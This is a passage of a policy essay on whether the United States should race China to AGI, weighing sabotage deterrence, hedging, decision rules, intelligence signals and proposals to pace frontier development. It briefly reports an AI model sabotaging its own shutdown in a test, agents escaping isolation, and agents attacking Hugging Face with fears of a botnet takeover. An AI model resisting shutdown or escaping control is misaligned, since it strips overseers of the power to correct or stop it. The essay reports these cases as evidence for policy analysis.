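- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and America would have no rival to beat.
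- America might keep its project secret. But it would have to hide huge buildings, an enormous demand for electricity and the movements of many scientists.
- China might think it could win the race and prefer not to risk a war. But then the race would be close, and America would have no lead to spend on safety.

Spying creates a similar problem, because an American project will help China catch up if China can steal the research, and will give China more reason to attack if it can't. Even if America avoided a war, it would still have to keep control of an AI that had improved very quickly, and stop the few people in charge of it from dominating the country.

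Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. (Their printed table matches their explanation only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) A state with these payoffs should hold back unless it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above about 89%. Ignorance would then favour restraint, since few people are that sure China will race. But this result depends heavily on the payoff of 10, which is illustrative rather than estimated.

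The argument is most effective against people who are certain that AGI will bring a decisive advantage. The more certain they are, the stronger they should expect China's reasons for a preventive attack to be. Someone who expects a smaller advantage can avoid this conclusion, but will find it harder to explain why the race is urgent enough to put safety second.

It's also uncertain whether China would attack. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. An attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, or during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that were losing the race regularly went to war, but the players didn't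 have to live with the consequences.

Their hope that states could agree not to build superintelligence also has a weakness, because it depends on their belief that such a project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI development. That is plausible for a secret government laboratory. But if companies reach superintelligence by improving the models they already sell, the project and the business will use the same data centres, and a rival will find it much harder to tell them apart.

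### Could the threat of sabotage replace racing?

Holding back is frightening mainly because the rival might race anyway. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that a state that fears this could sabotage its rival instead of racing. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, if one state tried to build superintelligence, others would secretly damage its project, attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every state expected this, none would try.

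If the threat worked, it would change the payoffs. In the no-gain game, our payoff is 0 if we hold back while the rival races. Suppose sabotage could slow the rival enough to raise that payoff to 2. Holding back would then be better than racing if the rival raced, and just as good if it didn't. We wouldn't need to know in advance whether the rival would race, as long as we found out in time to stop it.

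Sabotaging a rival's project is hard because a state has to know that the project exists, where it is and how close it is to success. The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide their work, and mistakes are most likely once they do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state firing missiles at a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival is training its most advanced AI there. Even hitting the right data centre may not be enough, since researchers can improve their algorithms without a large one. In time, such improvements may allow a rival to train a dangerous system on many smaller computers in different places. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it permanently.

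It is also unclear whether milder kinds of sabotage would work. Cyberattacks have seldom done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between states with skilled hackers. If companies protected their projects better, perhaps with the help of AI, a rival might be able to stop them only with missiles. For deterrence to work, both governments would also have to understand the threat and believe it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum repeat a warning from nuclear history that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. They conclude that it's unclear whether deterrence or a race would be more likely to cause a nuclear war.

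False alarms would be common if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that in any given year there is a 2% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. Intelligence agencies would raise the alarm in 90% of the years when it was, and also in 5% of the years when it wasn't. The chance that an alarm is correct is:

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong almost three times out of four. If better monitoring reduced the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, about 79% of alarms would be correct, but roughly one attack in five would still be against a rival that had done nothing to justify it.

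## How can a government decide while these questions stay open?

A government can't wait until everyone agrees about AGI. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that experts may keep disagreeing until events settle the matter. (They say language models did most of the drafting, while people directed and checked the work.) They compare AGI to an attack on Taiwan, which American officials prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. But officials still have to decide how much to prepare and what to give up for it. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and a single example shows where the rules agree and where each goes wrong.

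### Three policies and one unknown

Suppose a government knows everything that matters except whether its rival is racing to AGI. It could start a crash programme, limit its own developers whatever the rival does (unilateral restraint), or hedge. Hedging here means protecting its laboratories from theft, testing models for dangers, gathering intelligence and building the capacity to speed up later. The payoffs in the table are invented.

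| Policy | Rival races | Rival does not race |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 4 | −6 |
| Hedge | 2 | 3 |
| Unilateral restraint | −6 | 5 |

If the rival isn't racing, a crash programme creates the dangers of haste needlessly. Restraint is the best policy in that case, but a terrible one if the rival is racing. Hedging is never the best choice in hindsight, just as fire insurance looks like a waste of money in any year without a fire.

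Let *p* be the chance that the rival is racing. Here *p* stays the same whatever the government does, so a reader who thinks that a crash programme would provoke the rival should think worse of it than these figures suggest. To find a policy's expected value, the government multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results:

Crash programme: 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6

Hedge: 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*

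Restraint: −6*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 11*p*

The hedge has the highest expected value if *p* is between 0.2 and about 0.82. Restraint is better below that range and the crash programme above it. At *p* = 0.4, the hedge is worth 2.6, restraint 0.6 and the crash programme −2. Two officials who put the chance of a Chinese race at 30% and 70% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should choose the hedge.

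Expected value is hard to use because it requires a probability. If respectable estimates of *p* run from 10% to 60%, the government will choose restraint or the hedge depending on whose estimate it uses. Tiny probabilities of enormous losses cause another problem. Someone who claims a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion points adds 1,000 points to one side of the calculation, and nobody can check either figure.

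### Choosing without a probability

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule that needs no probabilities, now called minimax regret. A policy's regret is how far its payoff falls short of that of the policy that would have been best. If the rival races, the crash programme would have been best, so the hedge has a regret of 2 and restraint a regret of 10. If the rival doesn't race, restraint would have been best, so the hedge has a regret of 2 and the crash programme a regret of 11. Under Savage's rule, the government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is the hedge. It would also choose the hedge if it picked the policy with the best worst-case payoff.

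But the rule doesn't use probabilities even when the government has good evidence for them. Without the hedge, the largest regret is 10 for restraint and 11 for the crash programme, so a government that followed the rule would hold back even if it were 90% sure that its rival was racing. At that probability, the expected value is 3 for the crash programme and −4.9 for restraint.

### What if the hedge doesn't work?

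The hedge does well in this example because its invented payoffs are good. A payoff of 2 against a racing rival assumes that the government notices the race in time, that it can speed up and that its laboratories have kept their secrets. If some of these assumptions failed and the payoff fell to −1, the hedge's expected value would be 3 − 4*p*, and it would be the best policy only if *p* were between about 0.29 and 0.64.

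If the payoff were below about −4.2, the hedge would not have the highest expected value at any *p*. But a government that minimised its largest regret would still choose the hedge at −5, because the hedge's largest regret would be 9. So a government shouldn't choose a middle course merely because it is in the middle. If a government calls its policy a hedge but has no spare chips, no plan for using them and laboratories that spies can easily enter, it has chosen something close to unilateral restraint.

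The crash programme's payoff of 4 is also questionable, because it depends on the assumption that racing a rival who is also racing usually ends well. If haste would probably lead to a loss of control, the payoff should be lower. If it is below 2 and the hedge works as first described, the hedge is better even against a rival that is certain to race.

### What is it worth to know?

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if a question is answered first. Suppose that *p* is 0.4 and the government can learn the truth before it chooses. It will then start a crash programme in 40% of cases and hold back in the other 60%, so it can expect:

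0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.6

Without the information, the government's best choice was the hedge, at 2.6. Learning the truth is therefore worth 2.0 points, which is large when the best payoff in the table is 5. With the weaker hedge, it is worth 3.2 points, because a government without a good hedge can lose more by guessing.

Real intelligence is worth less than this. Suppose that analysts are right 80% of the time, whether or not the rival is racing. If they report a race, *p* rises from 0.4 to about 0.73, and the hedge is still the best policy. If they report no race, *p* falls to about 0.14, and the government switches to restraint. The expected value of deciding after their report is 2.92, so the report is worth only 0.32. If the analysts were right 95% of the time, it would be worth about 1.5. However accurate a report is, it has no value if it could not change the government's policy.

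The most valuable information may be whether AGI would give the first mover a durable advantage, rather than what the rival is doing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants imagined that China might reach AGI before any American company. They considered responses that could help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous, and how seriously they took these depended on what they thought the first mover would gain. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gives a durable advantage. If it doesn't, the payoff for holding back against a racing rival is much better than −6, and it matters less whether the rival is racing.

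### Looking for a policy that works in many futures

Nobody can look up the value of *p* or the payoffs, and reasonable people will never agree on all of them. This situation is called deep uncertainty, and Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making to deal with it. Analysts start with a proposed policy and use a computer model to see how it performs in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They find the futures in which it does badly and work out what those have in common. Then they change the policy and test it again.

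The officials in the example can leave probability until last. They then need to agree only on whether a race is more than 82% likely, which is easier than agreeing on how likely it is. They should give up the hedge for a crash programme only if the probability is above 82%.

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine the philosophical case for robust satisficing, a rule often used with this method. The rule is to look for a policy that does well enough across a wide range of futures, rather than the best policy for the most likely one. If "well enough" means a payoff of at least 1, the hedge passes whether or not the rival races, while each of the other two policies fails in one case. With the weaker hedge, no policy passes in both cases, so the government has to lower its standard or invent a better policy.

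Whoever chooses the standard and the futures can influence the result without appearing to. If they leave out every future in which China races, unilateral restraint will look very robust. A robust policy is also not always a moderate one. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a study of climate policy, took account of disagreement between economic models without giving each model a probability. Its result favoured faster cuts in emissions over a compromise between fast and slow ones.

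Governments already do a simpler version of this. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency keeps a list of the capabilities the country needs for many different disasters. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends doing the same for AI. The list would be far longer than any budget allows, so officials would give priority to capabilities that are valuable in many futures or that protect cheaply against the worst ones. A team that can evaluate unfamiliar models meets the first criterion. A rehearsed procedure for shutting down a data centre might meet the second because it costs little, even though most governments will never use it.

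### Precaution against what?

Under the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that European Union law requires authorities to put health, safety and the environment before economic interests, and that the European Commission does not reduce such decisions to comparing economic costs and benefits. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for terrible outcomes whose probability nobody can estimate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that this principle would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence that it threatens human existence.

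Both sides of the argument about racing can claim to be cautious in this sense, because each recommends precautions against a different disaster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous, and therefore calls for conservative limits on their development. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, fear Chinese supremacy. They expect Beijing to sign an agreement and then cheat, so they think going as fast as possible is the only plausible way for the United States to stay ahead. In the example, the worst payoff is −6 for both the crash programme and restraint, so a government that looks only at the worst case has no reason to prefer either.

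To choose between them, we need an argument about how bad each disaster would be and whether anybody could recover from it. Most people would consider human extinction worse than Chinese domination. Extinction is also permanent, whereas empires have fallen and dictatorships have become democracies. An advocate of racing can answer that AGI might make a dictatorship permanent. Losing control of an AI might also do much less harm than extinction.

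Supporters of restraint and supporters of racing also have to show that their precaution would work. American restraint gives little protection against an uncontrollable AGI built in China, and racing does little to protect the United States from China if Chinese spies can steal the results.

Such arguments can make a large difference. If the crash programme's worst payoff were −60 rather than −6, because rushing needlessly might end in catastrophe, the crash programme would be better than the hedge only if *p* were above about 0.97. If losing to China had the −60 payoff instead, restraint would become unattractive at all but the lowest values of *p*.

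### When is it worth keeping options open?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when an act is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, being able to choose differently later has value. *Metis AI* (2026) explains how Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this idea. An investor who makes an irreversible commitment that could have waited gives up the chance to learn more first, so the expected profit should be large enough to make up for that loss.

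Suppose that the government hedges for a year at no cost and then learns for certain whether its rival is racing. If the rival isn't, the government gets 5 from restraint. If the rival is racing, the government starts its crash programme late and gets 3, not 4. At *p* = 0.4 it can expect:

0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2

That is far better than the 2.6 it would get from hedging for ever. But if a year's delay meant certain defeat, with a payoff of −6, waiting would be worth only 0.6, the same as unilateral restraint, because the government would learn the truth too late to use it.

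*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how to regulate a company whose technology can't be scaled back once it has spread. The company learns about the dangers both by using more of the technology, which may cause permanent harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The regulator knows less than the company, which may also gain more from success or suffer less from failure than everyone else.

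Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guarantee against bad outcomes. This is a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. A company that goes more slowly than the cap allows does so because it sees some value in caution, and its caution also benefits society. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the cap later. But their model does not include a rival country that can ignore the limit.

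Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains how such a rival can make waiting almost worthless. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that the rival will deploy an AGI if we don't, and that there is a 30% chance of disaster whoever does it. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 10 and the loser nothing. A disaster costs both sides *D*. Our expected payoffs are:

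Deploying: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3*D* = 7 − 0.3*D*

Waiting: 0.7 × 0 − 0.3*D* = −0.3*D*

Deploying is better by 7 whether *D* is a hundred or a million. The harm from the disaster appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so even the risk of extinction doesn't deter anyone. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse. He doesn't expect smaller accidents to stop such a race either. He would make developers pay for unsafe deployment and have the winner share the prize, so that coming second would be less terrible.

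The argument assumes that the rival will certainly go ahead, that the winner takes nearly everything, and that our waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. If waiting lowered the chance of disaster from 30% to 20%, perhaps because the rival no longer had to hurry, it would be the better choice whenever *D* was above 70. Tan also describes a race already under way. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, countries choose before the race begins, and a large enough danger does help them hold back. A government therefore has most to gain from keeping its options open before a race starts.

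### Four tempting shortcuts

After the attacks of September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney argued that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. The journalist Ron Suskind named his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* after this idea. In the example, a government that followed this doctrine would treat a *p* of 0.01 as 1 and start a crash programme, whose expected value would actually be −5.9. The expected value would have been about 3 if it had chosen the hedge, or 4.9 if it had chosen restraint.

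The doctrine also gives contradictory advice. A crash programme surely has at least a 1% chance of ending in a loss of control, so the government would have to treat that outcome as certain too. Small chances of huge losses do matter, but the right response is to multiply the loss by its probability and look for protection that sacrifices little. If holding back against a racing rival lost the government 1,000 points instead of 6, the hedge would be the best policy at *p* = 0.01, and the crash programme would still be the worst. Sarma and colleagues give a similar warning about the claim that it is always safer to prepare too much for AGI than too little. Taken to extremes, that claim can justify almost any spending on precautions, while the harms of bad regulation, such as research that nobody does, are hard to see.

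Other people demand proof before the government does anything, which means treating *p* as 0 until it reaches 1. If *p* is 0.4, a government that waits for proof of a race can expect 0.6 points, compared with 2.6 from the hedge. The standard of evidence should depend on the action. Police need less evidence to search a house than a court needs to imprison its owner, and a government needs less evidence to guard a laboratory than to start a crash programme. Advocates of racing and of restraint both misuse the demand for proof, usually by demanding it only from their opponents. Some want proof that AI is dangerous before they accept any safety rules, and others want proof that China is racing before they will pay for any protection against it.

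Another mistake is to assume the worst about one question and the best about another. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to break any agreement. They also cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow it. (Claude largely wrote the part of their article that contains these figures.) They take such results as a sign that AI is beginning to act to protect itself. Yet they recommend maximum speed without explaining how the United States would keep control of what it built. A supporter of restraint makes the same mistake by assuming that AGI would almost certainly escape control but that China would be sure to follow a good American example.

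A government can avoid this by writing down all the combinations. Suppose there is a 30% chance that China is racing and, independently, a 50% chance that the United States could control an AGI built in a hurry. The chance that both are true, which is the best case for a crash programme, is only 15%. The government may still decide to plan for that combination, but it should also consider the others, which together have a probability of 85%.

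Finally, people treat a lack of evidence about a rival as evidence of secrecy. Suppose an analyst starts with *p* at 0.4 and her sources would miss a secret programme 40% of the time, as in the earlier example. If she finds nothing, she should lower *p* to about 0.22. A colleague who instead decides that China must be hiding something and raises *p* to 0.9 will recommend a crash programme, though at 0.22 its expected value is about −3.8.

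### Which policies depend on which answers?

Sarma and colleagues distinguish policies that are useful no matter when AGI arrives from those that make sense only on certain timelines. They put technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination in the first group. The second group includes strict safety requirements in the near future, which make sense if AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense if it isn't. Policies can be sorted in the same way for the other disputed questions. The table shows how much five policies depend on the answers.

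| Policy | AGI soon? | Lasting advantage from being first? | Rival racing? | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan-style project | Essential | Essential | Essential, or at least likely | Haste does not cause a catastrophe |
| Export controls on chips | Helpful | Not essential | Not essential | The rival cannot smuggle, rent or replace the chips |
| Laboratory security | Not essential | Not essential | Not essential | Somebody wants to steal the models |
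| Safety testing | Not essential | Not essential | Not essential | Tests reveal dangers in time |
| Negotiated limit | Essential for a limit now | Not essential | Not essential | The danger is shared and others comply |

A Manhattan-style project needs more of these questions to have favourable answers than any other option does, because the case for it rests on every assumption of the racing argument. It could be less of a gamble if its leaders were able to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project, wants it to be able to abandon rapid development if AGI can't be built safely. Before each new stage, staff would have to make a positive case for safety, and a board with legal authority could refuse permission. The project would also develop ways to verify an international agreement, in case the country later wanted one. This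 is good advice but hard to follow, as the original Manhattan Project showed when nearly everyone stayed after learning that Germany had no bomb.

The case for export controls needs fewer assumptions. A government may want to keep advanced chips from a rival's armed forces even if AGI never arrives. Dodge and Hochberg report estimates that the Western advantage in key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, and think strict controls could make it ten. If these estimates are right, controls would matter most if AGI came within about a decade. After 20 years, between a sixteenth and a quarter of the advantage would remain.

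People also get around the controls. The same authors mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. They think this calls for tougher enforcement. But they also claim that computing power isn't amenable to inspections or ceilings, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to control where every chip goes. They could reply that a few factories are easier to monitor than a whole country's data centres, but supporters of a treaty could also start by monitoring those factories.

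Laboratory security is useful in nearly every future. If China is racing to build AGI, it will want to steal American models, and criminals will want to steal them either way. Stronger security also makes restraint safer, because rivals are less able to steal what a country has already built while it slows down. Guards, isolated networks and background checks do slow research and make it harder to hire foreigners. That is a reason to choose the level of security carefully, but not to wait to find out whether China is racing.

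Safety testing is useful for similar reasons. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model able to help someone design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so governments need access to models before release. Whoever turns out to be right about AGI, a government will want to know what such a model can do. How it should act on the results is more controversial. A rule that halts development after a bad result could make a country lose its lead, and rules that only large companies can afford to follow may protect those companies from competition. Testing is therefore a good hedge, but strict limits based on the tests need further justification.

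A negotiated limit depends less on whether the rival is racing now than on whether it would prefer that nobody raced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone. The agreement it proposes would therefore need global enforcement. It would also have to restrict both computing power and research on algorithms, since progress in either could make up for limits on the other. The paper concedes that Washington and Beijing are not yet worried enough to agree, and that the limit might fail if someone found a way to build AI with far less computing power.

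Dodge and Hochberg reject arms control partly because Germany and the Soviet Union violated earlier treaties. Those violations are a good reason to insist on verification, because a limit that only one side obeys is unilateral restraint, which has a payoff of −6 against a racing rival. But a treaty that one side partly breaks can still leave both sides safer than no treaty, so they would also need to show what would have happened without those agreements.

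RAND researchers have suggested several ways to combine such policies. Frelinger and Mueller call theirs "AGI Rideout", which is close to the hedge in the example. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, prepare to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons and try to keep as many long-term options as possible, but the plan is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) similarly treats resilience and risk management as central to competing in AI.

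Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would add mutual restraint and assurances between the two countries instead of threats of preventive war. That would make the hedge safer if China cooperated, but the plan would then depend on whether China will cooperate, which Frelinger and Mueller try to avoid. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that people need both a way to live with AI without losing meaningful control of their lives and enough international stability to build it. People could accept both aims and still disagree about how fast to develop AI.

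All these plans take time, and some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within a few years. Sarma and colleagues admit many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready by then, and they advise governments to begin immediately with whatever they can do fastest. A laboratory can restrict access to its models within weeks, but training a team of government evaluators or building spare computing capacity may take years. Until a government has these, its hedge will be closer to the weak version in the example, which is the best policy over a much narrower range of *p*.

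## What evidence would change the decision, and can states get it?

A government that hedges should be able to say what evidence it is waiting for. The table lists findings that should change a reasonable minister's decision, and who could make them.

| Question | Finding | Where it should move policy | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AGI feasible soon? | AI finishes week-long, open-ended jobs without human rescue | Towards urgency, whether for racing or for limits | Employers, independent testers |
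| Is AGI feasible soon? | New models take longer and longer to develop, despite more help from AI | Towards waiting | Evaluators inside AI companies |
| Is being first worth it? | In realistic exercises, forces whose AI is six months newer keep winning | Towards racing | Armed forces |
| Is being first worth it? | Agents keep escaping from well-built isolation | Away from racing | Evaluators inside AI companies |
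| Is a rival racing? | It takes chips from commercial users and puts them under central control | Towards racing, or at least a stronger hedge | Intelligence agencies, chip suppliers |
| Is a rival racing? | It lets foreigners inspect its largest data centres | Towards restraint | The inspectors |

Findings about whether AGI can be controlled, and whether building it first would bring a lasting advantage, do more to settle the argument between racing and restraint than a finding that AGI is close. Closeness alone doesn't settle it, because advocates of racing will want to hurry and supporters of restraint will want limits sooner.

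The US government could learn a lot about AGI's feasibility and desirability without China's help. American companies hold the best evidence of how fast AI is improving and how well anyone can control it, and Congress could require them to share that evidence. The armed forces can test at any time how much a newer model helps them. Only the question about China's programme depends on evidence that China may be trying to hide.

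### What would a Chinese crash programme look like from outside?

| Sign | What it can miss | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and smuggling | Chips made in China or rented abroad | Front companies hide the real buyer, and ordinary firms hoard chips when they expect new controls |
| Data-centre power | What the chips are doing, and work spread over many small sites | A site next to a steelworks can hide its demand |
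| Recruitment | Staff whom a company quietly moves to a new project | Institutes advertise posts to impress their funders |
| Sudden silence in publishing | Secret projects whose staff keep publishing harmless work | Companies also stop publishing to protect trade secrets |
| Budgets | Secret funds, and spending by state-owned companies | Officials announce money that nobody ever spends |
| Secrecy rules | Military projects that were secret from the start | Governments also impose them to stop spying and poaching |

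Chip purchases are probably the most useful sign of a crash programme, which could hardly do without chips. Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best of its chips that Washington lets them buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks this is because China is building up its own chip industry, which he considers many years behind. A government racing to build AGI would probably buy every good chip it could get, so the low orders are some evidence against a crash programme. But a government planning a huge project might refuse to depend on chips that Washington could cut off.

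Licence records don't include smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals. If the new rules work, they will slow Chinese companies down, but they may also make those companies harder to watch. Washington can tell from a licensed sale how many chips a buyer has, but it gets no such record when the buyer uses chips made in Chinese factories.

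National totals are much less useful than records of particular sites and people. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, points out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but uses almost two-thirds of it in industry, and that spare power can't replace missing chips. Recruitment is also easy to misread, because the few famous scientists who return to China attract a lot of attention. In research Qian cites, 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. A better sign of a crash programme would be dozens of engineers leaving several Chinese companies within months for an employer that none of them would name.

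Announced budgets can mislead even in an open country. Dodge and Hochberg write that spending on the $500 billion Stargate project had fallen well behind what its backers announced. A Chinese analyst who took the announcement literally would have overestimated the American effort.

Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Suppose an analyst gives a crash programme a 10% chance and then sees three signs, each three times as likely if there is a programme as if there isn't. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the probability rises to 75%. But even without a crash programme, new American chip controls could make Chinese companies publish less, guard their staff more closely and switch to Chinese chips. If the three signs shared that cause and always appeared together, they would count as one sign, and the probability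 would rise only to 25%.

### Tying a policy to a finding

Officials can decide in advance how they will respond to a particular finding. For example, a government with a reserve of chips could announce that it will give them to its laboratories if two intelligence agencies independently conclude that a rival has put 200,000 AI chips under one state command. The rule has to specify the measurement, the threshold, who decides whether the rival has crossed it, and the action that follows. It should also include a way to reverse the action if the finding turns out to be wrong. Such rules make it harder for politicians to interpret new evidence however they like, and they give the rival a reason to stay below the threshold.

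States have honoured some of these ties and broken others. In December 1979 NATO decided to put 572 new nuclear missiles in Western Europe from 1983 unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. The talks failed, and the deployment began on time despite enormous protests. In 1987 the two superpowers agreed to abolish all their missiles of that class. In August 2012, by contrast, President Obama warned that using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line". A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama asked Congress to authorise air strikes, but it never did, and he accepted a Russian plan for Syria to hand over its chemical weapons.

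NATO had set a date for deploying a fixed number of missiles, and the deployment would go ahead unless someone stopped it. Obama had not said how much evidence he would need or what he would do, and he needed new political support when the time came to act. A government that wants others to believe its rule should therefore make the promised action happen by default.

Even a well-written rule can fail, because the leaders who made the promise may lose power before they have to keep it. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the economist Guo Shan told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that President Trump had less room to deliver what he had promised China. A rival that knows the threshold can also stop just short of it, but a rule with a secret threshold can neither deter nor reassure the rival.

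Measurement errors cause trouble as well. Suppose that a law lets American companies slow down only while their estimated lead over China is above six months. The true lead is seven months, and the estimates are spread around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of two months. About 31% of estimates would fall below six and end the slowdown by mistake. If the law required two independent estimates in a row, the chance of a mistake would be:

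0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.10

The price is that the government would also take longer to notice a real loss of its lead.

### How far can democracies slow down?

In the autumn of 2026, Americans argued about a condition much like the one in that imaginary law. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in favour of pacing, or deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he was convinced because AI had begun to help build the next AI throughout the industry and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet.

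Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside their offices, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would require an antitrust exemption. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

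The American lead limits how far the companies can slow down. Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", partly through tighter chip controls and measures against distillation.

On 30 November he published a second part. The fullest account, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), is openly hostile to the plan. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Under this policy, the length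 of the delay depends on what Anthropic finds, but Anthropic itself decides whether the findings require it to wait, and it would lose by waiting.

Amodei also asked Congress to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

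How much such a wait delays a company depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose the wait is 90 days. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the company spends 90 days on work it could have done in 75, so it loses 15 days. If the model would double the speed of research, the company loses 45 days. The limit therefore slows a company most when AI is speeding up research most, which is presumably why Amodei compares it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. But a company that finished three speed-doubling models a year would lose 135 days over that year. At that rate, it would lose a six-month lead in about 16 months if China kept its usual pace.

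Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who objects that Amodei has no plan for restraining the officials who would enforce the limit, and that big companies would end up writing the rules. Others noted that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic may therefore lose its position by delaying, without slowing American AI much. For the same reason, the delay reduces the United States' lead over China very little.

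### How large a lead is enough?

People in Washington told Qian that a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with pacing. She asked them how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging from their policies, she thinks the answer is "the larger, the better". If so, no lead would ever be enough, and "get ahead first" would become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

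She argues that the obstacle is anxiety. Chinese models have consistently scored below American ones on benchmarks over the past year, but people keep citing other reasons to think China is about to win, such as its engineers, its electricity or its data. In many cases, they confuse what China's government hopes to do with what Chinese companies have done. Most of these factors would also make little difference to frontier AI during a slowdown of a few months.

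ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers the best reply to Qian, although it doesn't mention her question. It estimates how much of its lead America would lose by slowing down. It starts with Epoch AI's seven-month gap and adds two months for models that American companies have not yet released. But some of China's progress comes from following the United States, through distillation and copied methods, and because training data becomes much cheaper after American companies have paid for it first. The article compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding just behind the leader.

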